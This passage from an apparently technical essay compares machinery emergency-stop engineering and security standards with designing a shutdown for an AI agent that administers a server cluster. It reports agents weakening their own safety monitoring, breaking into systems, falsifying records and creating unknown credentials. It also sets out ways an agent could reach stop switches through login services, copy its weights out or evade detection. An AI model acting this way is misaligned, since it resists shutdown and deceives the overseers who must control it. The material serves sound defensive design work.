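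The manufacturer's advice after the Triton attack concentrates on access. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reports in *Schneider Electric Triconex TriStation and Tricon Communication Module* that in 2020 Schneider Electric told users to put safety systems on isolated networks and never to connect the engineering workstations to any other network. It also said operators' screens should show an alarm whenever the controller's key switch is in the "program" position. The key switch is the most interesting of these measures for an AI stop, because a person has to be at the controller to turn it. CISA writes that the company "continues to recommend" these steps, so Triton may not have prompted them. The formal rules for machinery changed more, having until then left security largely to other standards.

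### What the security standards add

In 2023, IEC replaced its 2019 technical report on security for machine safety systems with a technical specification, IEC TS 63074. The specification applies parts of IEC 62443, the general series of security standards for industrial automation, to control systems that carry out safety functions. It focuses on intentional malicious actions and defines an attack as an assault on a system "that derives from an intelligent threat". This definition doesn't require the threat to be human, though IEC presumably had people in mind.

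The introduction gives several reasons why safety systems have become more exposed to threats. Engineers can reprogram machine functions, including safety functions. Factory and office networks exchange data directly, manufacturers reuse third-party software, and suppliers routinely maintain machines remotely. The safety-related control system is part of the machine's control system, so the same threats can reach it.

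The specification arranges its countermeasures under seven headings from IEC 62443. For a press with a programmable safety controller, they could mean the following:

| Requirement | Example on the press |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | The safety controller accepts changes only from named engineers |
| Use control | An engineer who may read the settings cannot necessarily change them |
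| System integrity | The controller detects an altered program and stops the press |
| Data confidentiality | Passwords and safety settings are not readable on the network |
| Restricted data flow | The office network has no route to the safety controller |
| Timely response to events | Someone receives an alert about a change and acts on it |
| Resource availability | A flood of network traffic cannot keep the stop from running |

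Several of these resemble the separation that IEC 61508-3 requires between programs on one computer. But a designer who protects the stop against an attacker also has to consider that the attacker may search for the one case the analysis missed.

A security assessment also goes out of date sooner than a failure rate. The tables in ISO 13849-1 assume 20 years of use, but a newly discovered weakness can suddenly make a controller easy to attack without any change to the machine. IEC TS 63074 therefore has an annex on events that should trigger a new assessment.

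The specification does not cover tampering with the hardware, such as changing the wiring in the control cabinet or bypassing a switch, although this would have the same effect on the press as an attack within its scope. For hardware tampering, IEC refers to other standards, including ISO 14119, which covers guard switches.

### What EU law requires from January 2027

Security becomes a legal requirement for machine safety functions on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive. The most relevant clauses in its Annex III are 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, and 1.2.1, on the safety and reliability of control systems.

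| Clause | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.9 | All machinery | Adequate protection of critical software and data "against accidental or intentional corruption" |
| 1.1.9 | All machinery | Evidence of any intervention in the software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not |
| 1.2.1 | All machinery | Control systems that withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation" |
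| 1.2.1 | All machinery | No changes to settings or rules, by the machine or its operators, that could lead to a hazardous situation |
| 1.2.1 | All machinery | Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command |
| 1.2.1 | Self-evolving or autonomous machinery | No actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space" |
| 1.2.1 | Self-evolving or autonomous machinery | Records of the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, kept for one year |
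| 1.2.1 | Self-evolving or autonomous machinery | The possibility of correcting the machine at all times to keep it safe |

The clause on settings and rules expressly covers the machine's learning phase. This goes further than the failure calculations in ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, which do not cover a working controller that changes its own stop path. The clause on malicious attempts is less helpful here because it mentions only third parties, and a machine's own controller is hardly one. Clause 1.1.9 does not limit who or what might cause the corruption. Together, the clauses seem to forbid a design in which a learning controller could rewrite the rules that stop it, even if no outsider is involved.

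The wording still leaves "adequately", "where appropriate" and "reasonably foreseeable" open to interpretation. The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that has finished learning and no longer changes in use. The clause may cover such a model anyway, because it also applies to logic designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour are in Part A of Annex I, the list with the stricter assessment procedures.

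The Regulation also applies only to machinery, which it defines as having at least one moving part. An agent that controls a robot arm may therefore come under these clauses, but one that administers servers does not.

EN 50742 is meant to give manufacturers a way to meet both clauses. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported in October 2026 that the final draft had gone to its final vote. Manufacturers who already use IEC 62443 can build on that standard, and others can follow a method made for machinery. That method rates how exposed a machine is and how capable an attacker might be and how much time they would have. It then assigns each safety function a security level, from 0 for completely isolated networks to 3 for the most serious attack potential. These levels are in effect a rough scale for s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but they do not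 measure how often attempts occur.

CENELEC adds in the 2025 draft that security weaknesses cannot create new hazards. This is reasonable for a press, because the ram can crush a hand with or without an attacker, and the ordinary risk assessment already includes that danger. It would be a poor assumption for an AI agent with general access to computers, since nobody has a complete list of the harm it could do.

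The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus obliges the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems in machinery to Annex III, and the European Union wants them to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment itself does not change clauses 1.1.9 or 1.2.1, as the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* shows.

### Linked failures in an AI shutdown

The attackers in the Triton case were people outside the plant. With an AI agent, the system people want to stop could itself work against the stop. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine what this means for shutting down an AI by cutting off its electricity. Their white paper, published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on 28 October 2026, treats a power cut as a last resort, needed only if earlier responses have failed.

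They list four ways in which that could happen:

- The developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to act, because the system is operating on its own.
- Someone or something has turned the system's own credentials and monitoring against its operators.
- Nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

If each of these four failures had a one in ten chance of happening and they were independent, all four would coincide once in 10,000 emergencies. Colgan and colleagues reject this kind of reasoning because a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. It could also interfere with the computers that would carry out the order, or give its operators false information so that they see no reason to act. All four failures at once would then be "the situation an adversarial system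 would try to arrange" rather than bad luck.

The logic is sound, and it applies beyond power cuts to any set of safeguards that one system can influence, even if they work perfectly in every test. The malware in the Saudi plant, which was allegedly meant to disable the protection and hide the danger at the same time, is a small-scale example.

But the failures can also be linked without any adversary. In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a company runs a modified model on rented servers and sees nothing wrong because the agent falsifies its records. The model's original developer cannot step in either, but that is because the licence gives it no control over the modified agent or the servers, not because of anything the agent did. Commercial pressure can likewise make a developer, a cloud provider and a customer all slow to act on the same day. So a designer should distrust the multiplied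 figure even for an agent that would not try to avoid a shutdown.

How often real agents act on their own safeguards is a separate question from whether a stop would hold if they did. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but it could not fully explain the behavior.

### Over-persistence or opposition

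An over-persistent agent keeps working on its task when it should give up or ask, and treats a safeguard as one more obstacle, without aiming to escape control. Most known incidents may be of this kind. An agent's attack on Hugging Face prompted a bill on government-ordered shutdowns. DW's later article, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), describes the agent as having broken in to try to fulfil its task.

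If this reading is right, much of the machinery engineer's approach still applies. An agent that ends a monitoring program to free up memory has no reason to disable the power switch, because the switch uses no memory. Its effect on the monitoring program is more like a fault in a shared component. Separation is enough to prevent that, so a stop outside the agent's working environment would still work.

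Machinery standards also have a category between faults and attacks, foreseeable misuse, that fits this behaviour fairly well. Operators who bypass an inconvenient guard act deliberately but don't want anyone to get hurt. The usual remedies are to make bypassing harder and to remove the reason for it. For an agent, removing the reason could mean providing an approved way to ask for more memory or to report that a task is impossible.

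An over-persistent agent has the same reason as Russell's coffee robot to get around a stop that keeps it from finishing its task. During that task, its actions against the stop could be as well targeted as those of an agent that opposes human control in general. The two agents would differ in how many safeguards they acted against and for how long.

That difference suggests what evidence would tell the two apart. The two explanations lead to different expectations in situations that testers could set up or look for in the records of real incidents:

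| Situation | Over-persistent agent | Agent that opposes being stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard does not obstruct the task | Leaves it alone | May still interfere with it |
| An approved way to finish the task is available | Uses it | May interfere anyway |
| Only one of several safeguards obstructs the task | Interferes with that one at most | May interfere with others too |
| Someone has cancelled the task | Has no further reason to interfere | May continue |
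| Staff ask what the agent changed | Usually tells them | Has a reason to conceal it |

The case with several safeguards is the most useful for designing a stop because it tests whether their failures are linked. Suppose an agent's task requires more memory, and the agent can reach both a monitoring program and an unrelated shutdown script. If it ends the monitoring program but leaves the script alone in hundreds of varied trials, that is evidence of over-persistence. If it repeatedly disables both, the task does not explain its behaviour, and multiplying their failure rates is not a valid way to estimate the chance that both safeguards fail.

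Concealment is weaker evidence that an agent opposes being stopped than it may seem, because an agent may also hide what it did if it learned in training that admitting a broken rule lowers its score. A plain report of the change somewhat supports over-persistence as the explanation. An agent's own account of its motives should count for little either way, since it may be wrong or incomplete even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

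The tests are also better at showing that an agent opposes being stopped than at ruling it out. Repeated interference with safeguards unrelated to its task would be good evidence of opposition. But an agent that opposes being stopped and recognises a test could behave exactly like one that is only too persistent at its task, until it has a real opportunity to resist. Records from ordinary use help because the agent has less reason to think it is being tested, but they contain few clear cases.

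Tests could not easily show that opposition is rare enough to ignore, either. In the example with two safeguards, the actor becomes the main cause of both failing together once it is present on more than one occasion in 500,000. To show with 95% confidence that an agent tries less often than that, testers would need about 1.5 million realistic trials without a single attempt. A designer who wants to multiply the two failure rates would do better to show that the agent cannot reach or influence at least one of the safeguards, which requires checking accounts, networks, wiring and the people who give the order to stop.

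## Where a stop path could lie outside an AI model's reach

Whether an agent can reach a stop depends on the accounts, networks and wiring around it. Suppose an agent administers a cluster of 500 servers in one data centre. It installs updates, moves work between servers and restarts programs that crash, so it has administrator rights over all 500 servers and the cluster manager. The agent's model runs on eight of the servers, which fill two racks. The company that owns the cluster wants a stop that works even if the agent misuses its rights.

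### Seven places to stop the agent

The company could intervene at seven points, from the agent's own software out to the building's power supply. The speeds in the table are rough estimates and leave out the time people take to decide.

| Stop point | What it stops | Speed | What else it halts | What it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | The agent's next command | Under a second | Nothing | The same program, account and server |
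| Container | The agent's programs on one server | Seconds | Nothing | The operating system and the administrator account |
| Hypervisor or cluster manager | The agent's programs on every server | Seconds to a minute | Other programs in the same virtual machines | The administrator credentials |
| Management controller | One server | Seconds | All other work on that server | The mainboard, and often an internal connection and stored passwords |
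| Network switch | Communication, but not computation | About a second | Other traffic through the same ports | Often the login system |
| Rack power unit | Every server in the rack | About a second | All other work in the rack | The login system, if staff operate it over a network |
| Facility supply | The whole data centre | Seconds if the switch also cuts off backup power, otherwise hours or days | All customers' work, and the cooling | Nothing, if someone operates it by hand |

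The program that carries out the model's commands can refuse the next one. This stop is precise and nearly instant, but the program is part of the main controller. If the program hangs or the agent edits it, the stop no longer works.

A container keeps a group of programs apart from the others on a server, although they all share one operating system. Ending the agent's container leaves the rest of the server running. But cluster managers normally restart programs that stop unexpectedly, to keep services online when a server fails. Unless the stop also cancels the restart, the agent may be running again within seconds. An emergency stop under ISO 13850 has to stay in force until a person resets it, so a stop that lets the container restart by itself does not meet that requirement.

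The cluster manager can cancel both the agent's programs and their restarts on every server. This is probably the best of the seven stops for an agent that has crashed or got stuck, but it is not independent of an agent whose job is to run the cluster manager. Even a proof that the hypervisor keeps its virtual machines apart would not help, because an agent with the manager's credentials does not need to break that isolation.

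Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the mainboard with its own network connection. Staff can use it to switch the server off remotely, even if the operating system has crashed. But anyone with administrator rights on the server can often send commands to the controller through an internal connection. The company has to close that connection or assume that the agent can reach the controller.

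A network switch can cut the agent off from the outside world while its programs keep running. Because the model is spread over eight servers that constantly exchange results, cutting the links between them also halts the model. Staff can easily reverse this step, so they can reasonably take it early, on weak evidence.

A rack power unit distributes electricity to the servers in a rack, and many units can switch each outlet separately. A server without power stops regardless of its software. If staff cut power to the two racks that run the model, the other 492 servers keep working, which limits the disruption. However, any programs the agent has already started on those 492 servers also keep running.

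In general, a stop that targets the agent more precisely also shares more components with it. Only software close to the agent's programs can distinguish them from everyone else's. A switched power outlet cuts off everything plugged into it, but nothing the agent writes on a server changes how the outlet's contacts open. Giving the model its own racks is a fairly cheap way to make a power switch somewhat more precise.

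Speed matters less in choosing between these stops than the table might suggest. If staff may take 30 minutes to clear an alert, as at OpenAI, it makes little difference whether the switch then takes one second or ten.

### Indirect routes to the switch

An agent may be able to reach a stop without having its password. Suppose the rack power units are on their own network and accept commands only from one engineer's workstation. The engineer logs in through the company's sign-on service, which runs on the cluster. The agent administers that service, so it could give itself the engineer's access or lock the engineer out. The arrangement can also fail without misuse, because if staff cut power to the servers that run the sign-on service, nobody can log in to switch off the rest.

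Engineers call a connection out-of-band if its network, credentials and hardware are separate from those of the system it controls. To check whether a stop path is out-of-band, a company can start at the power switch and list everything that could change what the switch does, including the login service, the source of software updates, the workstation and the people who give the order. The company then does the same for each item on the list. A path is safe if it ends at something the AI model cannot alter, such as a key that someone has to turn in a locked room.

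This check is much easier than predicting the agent's behaviour, since a data centre has a limited number of accounts and cables. But it goes out of date whenever someone changes the configuration, and the agent makes many of the changes on this cluster.

### The press circuit in a server rack

The company could build a close copy of the press's stop circuit for the two racks that run the model:

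| Press | Server racks |
|---|---|
| Main controller | The model, the software that carries out its actions and the cluster manager |
| Emergency stop button | A button in the control room |
| Safety relay | A small stop controller that runs no other software |
| Contactor K1 | The switched outlets of the rack power unit |
| Contactor K2 | A contactor in the cable that feeds the rack |
| Mirror contacts and feedback loop | Auxiliary contacts on both switches, with wires back to the stop controller |
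| Springs that open the contactors when the coils lose current | Switches that stay on only while the stop controller energises them |
| Monitored start | A start button at the rack, which works only if both switches have opened |

The rack power unit's outlet switch and the contactor are in series, so either one can cut the power. They should also receive commands by different routes. If the stop controller reaches the rack power unit over an out-of-band network and the contactor through a pair of wires, someone with a stolen password might be able to disable the outlet switch but not the contactor. The management controllers would make a worse second channel than the contactor, because one faulty update could disable all of them.

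Defaulting to off is the hardest part to copy, because data centre operators sell continuous service. Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher who proposed a keep-alive signal for chips, tells Hall that a message might have to arrive every minute. At eight AI chips per server, the cluster's 4,000 chips would need about 2.1 billion messages a year. If one message in a million went missing, about six chips would stop every day. If each chip instead waited until three messages in a row were missing, random losses would almost never stop one, but the agent could keep running for up to three minutes after someone cut the signal. If the network carrying the messages failed, all 4,000 chips would still stop together.

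Sending the stop signal to the power switches of two racks would be far less disruptive than sending it to every chip. It would also need only a few short wires, so there would be fewer ways for it to fail.

### Confirming that the computation has stopped

If the company stops the agent by cutting the power, mirror contacts can confirm the stop as they do on the press. Stops that leave the power on are harder to confirm.

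The agent administers the software that produces the cluster manager's list of running programs, so the list is not an independent check on whether the agent's programs have stopped. Even if the agent has not altered it, the list may omit a program that is running under another account or waiting for a timer to start it. Ending a computation also does not require any single component to move, whereas opening a contactor moves its carrier.

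Power draw provides evidence, from outside the servers, of whether a model is still running. Suppose each server draws 10 kilowatts (kW) at full load and 2 kW when idle. A meter on one server's outlet would easily reveal whether a large model was still running there. A meter for a whole cluster of 500 servers could miss one server at full load. The cluster should draw 1,000 kW when idle, so a 1% error would be 10 kW, which is more than the 8 kW that server adds. Even a meter on each outlet could miss a small script that adds 20 watts, and such a script may be enough to restart the agent later.

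A power meter can also fail dangerously, because a broken meter might show zero while the server is still running. On the press, a broken feedback wire only prevents a restart. A meter would need a similar safeguard, such as a regular test signal that shows it is still measuring.

If the network switch counts no data leaving the racks, the agent is not acting on other computers through the switch's cables, though it may still be computing. Continued traffic does not prove that the agent is active, because operating systems exchange routine messages and encryption hides their content.

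*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists classifying workloads from external measurements as a possible control on data centres, along with chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips. Combining power and traffic measurements should work best for large models, which use many chips for long periods. For smaller ones, the company would do better to cut the power, confirm the cut with an auxiliary contact, and inspect the storage before switching the servers on again, because a program that the agent has set to run at start-up could undo the stop.

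### Who operates each stop

One company owns everything in the example, but on rented servers, the cluster manager, the racks and the power supply may each belong to someone else. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore describe stops by intervention level and by owner. The levels range from the hardware and buildings that support an AI system to the software and communications through which it acts. The owner is whoever has technical control of the switch, which may not be the company that developed the AI.

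The right level for a stop depends on the incident. If someone is misusing a commercial model, the suggested measures are filtering network addresses, restricting access to the model, blocking the software through which it acts, or disconnecting chips. Whoever orders a shutdown has to find out where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who is responsible for that measure, and how to contact them. That person also needs a way to verify that the measure worked.

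Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the end:

| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and withdrawal of credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
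| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre operator | Someone misses a network path, or the legal authority is unsuitable or untested |
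| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

According to the paper, tests show signs that agents may be able to evade detection on rung 1. Rung 2 is vulnerable to agents obtaining and using credentials unknown to their operators, which has already happened. In the paper's example, an agent on rented servers creates further accounts under its deployer's verified billing arrangement, so no complete list of its access exists.

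This order limits the damage to everyone else, but if the agent might resist, trying one rung at a time shows it that staff want to stop it while it can still act. In the example, the company could first start a power-off timer for the two racks, like the one that removes a drive's torque. The agent would then have only minutes to respond, and the switch would already be outside its control.

### Why cutting the grid supply may not stop the servers

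Rung 6 is weak because data centres have batteries and generators to keep the servers running if the grid fails. This is the reverse of the de-energise-to-stop principle, because losing grid power starts another supply.

NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes how backup power works in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. When the voltage drops, batteries take over at once and only need to last until the voltage recovers or a generator starts. Some sites have central battery systems of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW), while others have small ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts (kW) in the racks. In a third design, a flywheel keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

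Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid. Grid operators have described several such events in Virginia. On 10 July 2024, a transmission line fault caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and about 1,500 MW of data centre load moved to backup power. Most of it moved at the third dip, because many sites switch over after three disturbances within a minute. These sites stay on backup power until someone switches them back by hand, and about 1,260 MW did not return to the grid for hours.

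A similar event in February 2025 was about as large, according to the grid operator PJM. The largest came on 22 July 2026, when a conductor on another line pulled loose. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that nearly 3,000 MW switched to backup power within half a minute of the fault. The sudden loss of load raised the grid voltage, which drove more data centres off the grid about a minute later. In all, about 3,800 MW switched over, and the owners moved it back to the grid within 30 minutes.

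None of these events tested a deliberate power cut, because the data centres' own equipment disconnected them. The grid operators measured the load on the grid, not whether every server kept running. But the events show how readily backup systems take over, automatically and on a very large scale. PJM thinks the sites disconnect too early, and NERC expects to set requirements in 2027 for staying connected during such dips. Those requirements should make needless transfers to backup power rarer, but it would still take over after a real cut.

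For the two racks in the example, the company therefore has to install both power switches between the last battery and the servers. If each rack has its own battery, opening a contactor in the cable to the rack only moves the servers to battery power. The company could instead leave these racks without backup power. A grid failure would then stop the agent, but a harmless voltage dip of 50 milliseconds might also stop it.

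### Shut-off built into chips

A switch built into the chip would move with the chip, and no battery could bypass it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid operating licence, Axios reports. The think tank said versions of the technology existed but needed hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them.

The most general proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which can enforce rules on what the AI chip does. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys. It could also be built to blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it. *Technical Options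 for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers changes to new chips, retrofits to existing ones, and versions that change only the firmware or software. Britain's research funding agency ARIA commissioned that study.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead spreads the shut-off across the chip. Thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of logic that the chip needs, and each block lets its piece work only while it has valid authorisation. This is like extending the K1 and K2 arrangement to thousands of contactors in series. Keeping the chip running without authorisation would require defeating a great many blocks, but a flaw in one block could stop a chip that should be running. The design mixes different types of block so that one weakness does not affect them all.

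None of this gives a company a stop it can install today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. Chips take years to design and manufacture, and replacing those in use takes even longer. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) covers slowing chips down instead of switching them off. Cloud providers can already suspend a customer's account or restrict its access to chips, but that doesn't help against an agent on servers that its owner runs, and a customer can move to a provider in another country.

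These proposals are mainly meant to let governments or chip makers control what the owners of chips do. They would also help against the agent in the example, because administrator rights over a server do not let anyone create a valid licence. But a licence is a slow emergency stop unless it expires quickly. A chip with a one-month licence may run for up to a month after the issuer decides to stop it. The issuer is also a common cause of failure, because a thief with its signing keys could keep every chip running and an outage could stop them all.

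### Tests and drills

Regular testing reduces the time a machine stop is out of order without anyone knowing. Suppose a hidden fault disables a stop once in ten years on average. If staff test it every month, the interval used for relay outputs at PL e, and repair any fault at once, the stop is out of order about 0.4% of the time. With yearly tests, the figure is about 5%. If nobody ever tests it, it has a 39% chance of no longer working after five years.

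An AI stop probably needs more frequent tests than a contactor, because a password can expire, someone can connect a new server to the wrong outlet, or an update can reopen the management controller's internal connection. Nobody has published a rate for such faults, so the calculation for the press can't be repeated here, and the reliability of an untested AI stop is unknown even if its design looks good.

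No AI company appears to have published results from a full shutdown drill, including the time from alarm to power-off and a list of what kept running. Most published tests cover monitoring. Axios reports that the research group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. That exercise tested the monitoring that would trigger a stop, but not the power switching.

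A company could estimate fairly quickly how often a stop fails. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than one time in ten, the company would need 29 drills without a failure. For one time in 100, it would need about 300. If it fitted all 125 racks in the cluster with the same switches and tested one rack each night, after moving the work elsewhere, it would complete 300 tests in ten months and test each rack about every four months.

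These partial tests would show whether the switches open, but not whether the button, the stop controller and the staff work together. To test that, the company has to actually stop the model's two racks occasionally, preferably without warning the staff on duty. It should record how long the decision took, what restarted by itself and which services failed unexpectedly. Even a perfect record would cover only faults, not deliberate resistance, because an agent that does not resist in a drill might act against several safeguards at once in a real emergency.

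### Stops that people bypass

A company that finds its stop too expensive to test may also be tempted to switch it off to save money. Machine operators have faced the same temptation for decades. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a study for Germany's accident insurers, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) asked 940 people about guards and other protective devices on machines in metalworking companies. About two thirds were safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed just under 37% of the devices, permanently or temporarily. They also thought about a third of companies tolerated this.

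When asked for reasons, the respondents most often mentioned time, with faster work, pressure to perform and higher output making up 43% of the answers. In a separate survey of 202 cases in factories, 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main explanation either.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a follow-up survey of 839 people from many industries between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the bypass was permanent. Comparing the two surveys doesn't establish an improvement, because the earlier one counted devices in metalworking and the later one counted machines across industry. In wood and metal companies, the later estimate was 39.6%. Both surveys relied on opinions rather than inspections, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

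The details are more useful for designing an AI stop. Respondents most often linked bypassing to troubleshooting (63.3%), when a worker needs to see the machine move and the guard prevents it. While 45.4% said people often or permanently bypassed movable guards, only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypass. Where superiors tolerated bypassing, an estimated 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere.

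People may bypass a stop for an AI cluster in the same way. If a keep-alive signal halts the model twice a week for no good reason, an engineer will be tempted to lengthen the time limit from one minute to a day, or to bridge the contactor, supposedly only until the fault is fixed. Someone might ask the agent to deal with the interruptions. Vermeer's point that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch also applies to maintaining one. The surveys suggest that a warning in the manual will not be enough. The company has to make the stop less disruptive, for example by limiting it to two racks, and provide a maintenance mode so that nobody needs to improvise one. It could also have the stop controller report every bypass to someone whose bonus does not depend on keeping the model running.

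### Copies elsewhere

None of the seven stops reaches a copy of the agent in another data centre. Vermeer tells Hall that a local cut-off is trivial but a global one is almost impossible. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and note that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more sites could run a copy than could have trained the original.

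The company can still slow copying by setting a fixed limit on outgoing traffic from the model's racks, on a switch that the agent does not administer. If the model's stored parameters take up one terabyte, sending them at 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, so a copy could leave the building while staff were still using their 30 minutes to check an alert. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take about 22 hours, giving the people at the power switch much more time.

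The limit does not help if the agent can work without its own parameters. A small program with a stolen account could call the same model, or a similar one, through a commercial service. The service's provider would then have to find out which account the program uses before stopping it. Chip licences could in principle stop copies in other buildings, but only on chips that require a licence. The think tank behind the 2024 proposal said that countries with advanced chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all of those chips.

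## What AI shutdown laws and proposals say about independence

The company in the example could choose to install two power switches, but US law would not require it to install any. When Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a kill switch bill in July 2026, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu pointed out in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that developers had no legal duty to keep a working means of intervening if a model behaved dangerously. Several bills and proposals would create such a duty. They differ in who may order a shutdown, but so far none clearly requires the stop to work without relying on the model or on software the model can change.

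### The AI Kill Switch Act clause by clause

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these texts. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover a company that offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the rules through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency. The clauses below are from the 13 July 2026 draft on Lieu's website. The House lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July.

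| Clause | What it would require | What it would mean for independence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | The company can stop inference (the running of the model), end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down | No condition on how the stop works |
| Graduated response | CISA considers steps from slowing the system to shutting it down, including a switch to an earlier version | None, and an earlier version may share the fault |
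| Voluntary standards | CISA publishes standards for shutdown within 180 days of enactment | They could cover independence, but companies could ignore them |
| Incident reports | The company reports serious incidents within 15 days, including interference with a shutdown instruction | Interference has to be reported, not prevented |
| Emergency order | After an incident, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown | The company carries out the order by its own means |
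| Audit | Once the company confirms a shutdown, CISA verifies it | The check comes after the emergency |
| Correction period | A technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery | No duty to look for defects |

The draft does not require separation, redundancy or advance testing. On the example cluster, a command to the cluster manager would stop inference and cut off users' access, so it would probably satisfy the first clause even though the agent administers that manager. This is equivalent to wiring a press's stop button to an input of the main controller. The bill doesn't prevent CISA from requiring more in its rules, but a future director could just as easily choose not to.

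The drafters anticipated that a model might resist shutdown, because their definition of a reportable incident includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its actions from a shutdown mechanism, and subversion of that mechanism. If an agent disables the stop, the company must report this within 15 days, and the Secretary may then order a shutdown. But the company may have no way to carry out that order except the stop that the agent disabled.

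The audit clause is better because it lets CISA inspect the site and look at the switches instead of relying on telemetry (the system's own operating data), which an agent that administers the servers might falsify. With either method, though, CISA would learn only whether one particular shutdown had worked, when it was already urgently needed. The draft doesn't provide for inspections before then.

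The penalties could give companies an indirect reason to build a good stop. A company that fails to carry out an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. But the correction period weakens this incentive. If a technical defect makes the stop fail in an emergency, the company could argue that it hasn't violated the law as long as it corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it.

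The 30 days allowed for repairs would matter less if companies had to test their stops. If a stop is tested monthly and develops a hidden fault once in ten years, it would be out of order about 1.2% of the time if every repair took the full 30 days, roughly three times as much as with immediate repair. Without tests, the 30 days may not begin until an emergency reveals the fault.

Lieu's office gives the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but the bill might not have covered it. The definition of an incident excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The sponsors could answer that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might have to decide whether the exclusion applies.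 The bill also appears not to cover a company that keeps a model entirely for its own use, because it applies only to companies that make the technology available to a third party.

Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026. Unless it does so before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The Senate bill

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require an emergency shutdown mechanism in advanced models sold in the United States. *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill* (Mark, 2026) reports that Kennedy wants developers, not the federal government, to decide when to use it. The bill differs from Lieu and Moran's on who controls the button, which is a separate question from whether the button works. Kennedy says he worries that a model that improves itself could act beyond effective human control, and a shutdown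 mechanism inside the model's own software would be a poor safeguard against that.

Kennedy asked the Senate in September for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, as Touchberry (2026) reports in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation by rushing to act before people understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. The Senate did not vote on the merits of the bill.

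Members of both parties had expected little progress. In Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026), Senator Mark Warner says that Congress does nothing "until we have a holy heck moment". Machinery rules have often followed accidents too, but adding a stop after an accident usually costs more than including one in the original design.

### California from SB 1047 to the 2026 report

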